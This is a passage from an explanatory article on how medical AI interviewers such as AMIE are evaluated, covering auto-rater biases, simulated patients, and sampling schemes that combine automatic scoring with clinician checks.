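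Tu and colleagues published one of these exchanges, about a patient with numb fingers. The critic suggested a reassuring sentence, and the doctor used it almost word for word in the next attempt. But they point out that the critic missed a fault: the doctor should have recommended an in-person examination. If AMIE also misses this when it scores the conversation, the score will rise even though the advice is still poor.

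### Where auto-raters changed the result

Tu and colleagues used a different auto-rater, Med-PaLM 2, to judge diagnoses, and told it to accept a more specific version of the right answer. For the first diagnosis on each list, AMIE's lead over the PCPs was significant when specialists judged the answers (p = 0.0017) but not when the auto-rater did (p = 0.14). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

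Random marking errors by the auto-rater are a likelier explanation for the gap than the specialists' leniency. The specialists had accepted diagnoses that were only closely related to the answer, but AMIE's lead was also significant when the researchers counted only the specialists' exact matches. Random errors make two competitors look more alike. Suppose AMIE's first diagnosis is right in 75% of cases and the PCPs' in 60%. If the auto-rater rejects 10% of the correct diagnoses and accepts 10% of the wrong ones, its marks will put the scores at 70% and 58%. The lead shrinks from 15 points to 12, which may be too small for a study of this size to detect.

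The auto-rater's overall trends were similar to the specialists', so it did not show that the specialists were wrong. But if Tu and colleagues had relied on it alone, they could not have reported a significant lead for the top diagnosis on the list, which matters most to a patient.

In their work on disease management, Liévin and colleagues encountered a bias that raised scores. While designing AMIE's planning component, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro as an auto-rater to compare AMIE's treatment plans with reference plans for 20 practice scenarios of three visits each. They shuffled the order of the plans and asked nine questions, such as which plan was safer, without allowing ties. Averaged across the questions, the auto-rater chose AMIE's plans in 75% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the design.

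Some of those wins may be deserved, since specialists also rated AMIE's plans above the PCPs' in the staged study. But Liévin and colleagues attribute the result partly to a known tendency of auto-raters to favor text written by language models, and warn of a bias toward longer answers. Two of the nine questions were about which plan was more detailed, so a longer plan would have an advantage even with an unbiased rater.

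The researchers still used the auto-rater to choose between designs, reasoning that it would favor all of them. The comparison is fair only if it favors them equally. One successful change was to write several drafts and combine them, which the researchers found produced more comprehensive plans. The higher score after this change may reflect better care, greater length or both.

The simulated version of the three-visit study shows both the appeal and the difficulty of automatic evaluation. Liévin and colleagues tested 12 configurations of the AI doctor on 100 scenarios of three visits, a total of 3,600 visits. With three specialists per visit, people would have had to make 10,800 assessments. The table shows some of the auto-rater's results for the full AMIE setup with three different base models:

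| Share of visits rated favorably | Gemini 1.5 Flash, unmodified | AMIE's version of 1.5 Flash (used with actors) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the patient's understanding | 77% | 81% | 96% |
| Appropriate management plan | 79% | 72% | 94% |
| Right diagnosis on the list | 91% | 92% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores highest throughout, but it also simulated the patients and served as the auto-rater, so it may have favored answers in its own style. It leads the tested version of AMIE by 21 points on the management plan, which is a matter of judgment, but by only about 4 on the diagnosis, which has a fixed answer. This pattern is consistent with such a bias, although there was also less room for improvement on the diagnosis.

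The 72% is also odd because specialists in the staged study found nearly all of the same system's plans appropriate. The conversations were different and the questions may not have been identical, but the auto-rater seems to have rated the appropriateness of plans much more harshly than people did.

The auto-rater was too lenient on empathy and clear explanation to be useful. It rated nearly every visit favorably for every configuration, so the researchers dropped both axes. It therefore can't replace human raters on these qualities, which accuracy scores also miss.

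### Checking auto-raters against people

Automatic grading is easier when the questions are narrower. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether a written reply meets a specific criterion, such as advising the user to call an ambulance. Its developers compared these decisions with physicians' decisions using the F1 score, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician on five of the seven themes. But the physicians disagreed with each other in more than a fifth of cases, so the average physician is not a demanding standard. Deciding whether a reply mentions an ambulance is also simpler than judging how well an interviewer led a conversation.

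Gong and colleagues compared the automatic rater in MAQuE, their benchmark for medical questioning, with seven people without medical training. The people read pairs of interviews and chose the better one or called a tie. Across 208 conversations by four models, the automatic rater's scores correlated with the human judgments at 0.99 for empathy, 0.92 for staying in the role of a doctor, 0.85 for coherence and 0.66 for clarity. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

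Lay raters are a sensible choice for clarity, since patients have to understand the questions. It's less reassuring that clarity had the lowest correlation.

The figure for empathy is surprisingly high. People chose between pairs while the auto-rater gave scores from 1 to 5, so the researchers must have converted the results somehow. If they compared average results for the four models, each correlation is based on only four points, and two unrelated sets of scores would produce a correlation of 0.66 or more about one time in six. A result of 0.99 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but it would show only that the auto-rater can rank four quite different models. It might fail to identify the more empathetic of two interviews by the same model.

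### Patients played by a language model

In CRAFT-MD, the patient model receives a written case and answers the tested model's questions in everyday language. A third model marks the final diagnosis by deciding whether it means the same as the correct one. Johri and colleagues took 2,000 cases from 12 specialties, mostly from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and tested several models, of which GPT-4 did best:

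| What GPT-4 had to work with | Accuracy with four answer choices | Accuracy without choices |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82% | 49% |
| An interview with the simulated patient | 63% | 26% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52% | 13% |

Without answer choices, GPT-4's accuracy fell by almost half when it had to obtain the facts by asking. Part of the problem was that it had to combine facts scattered through the conversation. When the researchers condensed the interview into one paragraph, accuracy with answer choices rose from 63% to 67%, but accuracy without them barely changed. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show why researchers should test the interview as well as the diagnosis.

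The dermatologists who checked the 180 conversations found that the patient model nearly always answered accurately when the case contained the answer. Johri and colleagues report 99.995% accuracy, which is puzzling because one error in 20,000 answers would require more than 100 answers per conversation. About 94% of the answers were relevant and complete, and the incomplete ones typically followed messages that asked several questions at once. Medical jargon appeared in 7% of conversations, though every original case contained some. The model that graded the diagnoses matched the experts' judgments 93% of the time.

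All 180 conversations concerned skin disease, so the check may not apply to chest pain or dizziness. The patient model also had trouble with questions that the written case didn't cover, replying either that it had no information or that it didn't have the symptom. For example, if a case describes a blood clot in the lung without mentioning the patient's legs, a good interviewer asks about swelling, the simulated patient denies any, and the interviewer wrongly becomes less suspicious of a clot. Johri and colleagues accept that such answers may have made the tested models look less accurate than they were.

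### Seven personalities

Patient-actors tend to be cooperative, so Tu and colleagues used simulated patients to test how AMIE handles uncooperative people. They gave the patient model seven personalities and ran each through all 159 scenarios, producing 1,113 conversations. Actors would have needed up to 371 hours to do the same.

AMIE's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the "normal" patient and the worried or chatty ones. It fell moderately with patients who were rude, easily offended or prone to exaggerate. It fell most with the patient whose English was poor, and this drop was significant for every list length from one diagnosis to ten.

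This is a useful warning, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the instructions. The prompt had the model play a patient who had arrived in the US a couple of weeks earlier and could not explain their condition properly. Anyone would find it hard to diagnose a patient under strict instructions to explain things badly. No PCPs interviewed these patients, so the test can't show whether AMIE handles poor English worse than a doctor would. The researchers had also adapted the simulator from the one they used to train AMIE, so even the difficult patients may have resembled its training data more closely than real patients would.

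Gong and colleagues changed their simulated patients step by step. After interviewing a basic patient, GPT-4o-mini made the correct diagnosis 58% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57% when they limited how many facts the patient gave per answer, to 52% when they added vague or colloquial language, and to 51% when they added emotion and faulty memory.

GPT-4o-mini's empathy score rose from 0.43 to 0.72 (out of 1) at the last step, when the patient gave it something to respond to. A benchmark that uses only calm patients may therefore underestimate how much empathy a system can show, and researchers should not compare empathy scores from tests with different kinds of patient.

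### Do simulated patients behave like people?

The dermatologists' check shows that a simulated patient can stick to its case file, but there is much less evidence on whether it behaves like a person.

Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, compared people and language models on the same kind of examination. They recorded 240 practice consultations in which French medical students played both doctor and patient. They then had language models play both parts in 11 of the same stations, and GPT-4o-mini scored the recorded and generated dialogues:

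| GPT-4o-mini's scores | Recorded students | Dialogues generated by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (out of 5) | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Fluency (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Facts from the patient's sheet that came up | 44% | 48% |

The auto-rater scored its own dialogues as more natural than conversations between people. The students were not trained actors, and their transcripts contained hesitations and some transcription errors, which probably lowered their scores. But real patients also hesitate, so a simulated patient's higher score for fluency and coherence is evidence that it differs from people, and possibly that the auto-rater is biased toward its own writing. The simulated patients also revealed slightly more facts, but this may be because the simulated doctors asked better questions, following a script based on the examiners' checklist.

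*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence from real symptoms. It randomly assigned users of the Fitbit health app to one of five AI interviewers. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average with the four that asked follow-up questions than with the one that let the user lead the conversation. In CRAFT-MD, follow-up questions had doubled GPT-4's accuracy when it had no answer choices. The cases and models were different, but the results from simulated and real patients both suggest that the system should ask more before it makes a diagnosis.

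The Oxford researchers found that chatbots did much better with simulated users than with real ones, which is a reason not to rely on the size of effects measured with simulated users. Simulated patients may be good enough to show which of two designs is better but still give a misleading estimate of how well either will work.

Researchers could test simulated patients directly by running several systems through the same scenarios with both actors and simulated patients. If both produced the same ranking and similar gaps between systems, researchers could use the simulation for routine comparisons with more confidence. Tu and colleagues had AMIE's consultations with actors for all 159 scenarios, but their published significance tests compare each difficult personality with the simulated "normal" patient.

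### Combining auto-raters with human checks

In a mixed design, an auto-rater scores every conversation and people check some of them. Breda and colleagues used this design to measure the accuracy of SymptomAI, the system in the Fitbit study. Of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Clinicians examined a random 517 of these cases, taking more than 250 hours, or about half an hour per case. The researchers used the clinicians' judgments to develop and validate an auto-rater, then applied it to all 1,228 cases and to 1,509 from a separate survey of the US population. It found the reported diagnosis among SymptomAI's first five in 78% of the Fitbit cases and 73% of the survey cases.

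At the same pace, clinicians would have needed about 1,070 more hours for the cases they didn't examine. This figure somewhat overstates the time saved, because the clinicians had also written their own diagnoses for comparison. Neither the clinicians nor the auto-rater could correct a participant who had misremembered what the doctor said.

Mixed designs are especially useful for finding rare problems. Suppose an auto-rater reads 10,000 conversations and flags 600 as possibly unsafe. Clinicians check a random sample of both groups:

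| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 600 | 9,400 |
| Checked by clinicians | 200 | 400 |
| Unsafe among those checked | 120 (60%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Estimated unsafe in the whole group | 360 | 47 |

The estimated total is 407 unsafe conversations, or about 4%, whereas the auto-rater flagged 6%. At four minutes each, the 600 checks take 40 hours, while reading every conversation would take about 670 hours.

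Checking only the flagged conversations would take even less of the clinicians' time, but they would never learn about the estimated 47 unsafe conversations that the auto-rater missed. That estimate is also the least certain. Finding two unsafe conversations in a sample of 400 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 170 for the whole unflagged group. If missed harms matter most, the team should spend more of its clinicians' time on conversations that the auto-rater did not flag.

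The same approach can correct average scores. Suppose the auto-rater gives AMIE an average of 4.5 for empathy and the PCPs 3.7. In a random sample, its scores are higher than clinicians' scores by 0.4 points for AMIE and 0.1 points for the PCPs. The corrected averages are 4.1 and 3.6, and AMIE's lead falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The researchers have to check samples of both AMIE's and the PCPs' conversations, because subtracting the PCPs' 0.1 points from both averages would leave the lead at 0.8.

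The time this saves depends on how closely the auto-rater follows the clinicians from one conversation to the next. Suppose the clinicians' scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point. If the differences between their scores and the auto-rater's have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, having clinicians check 300 conversations gives an average about as precise as having them score 1,900 without an auto-rater. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the same 300 checks are only about as precise as 470 conversations scored without one.

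The team also needs to repeat the checks on a fresh sample whenever AMIE or the auto-rater changes, because a new version of AMIE may write in a style that the auto-rater overrates, and a new auto-rater may have different biases.

A study that uses both simulated patients and an auto-rater needs two kinds of check. Clinicians can read transcripts of the simulated conversations to judge whether the auto-rater scored them well. They can't tell from the transcripts what a real patient would have typed, so the team also has to run some of the scenarios with people.
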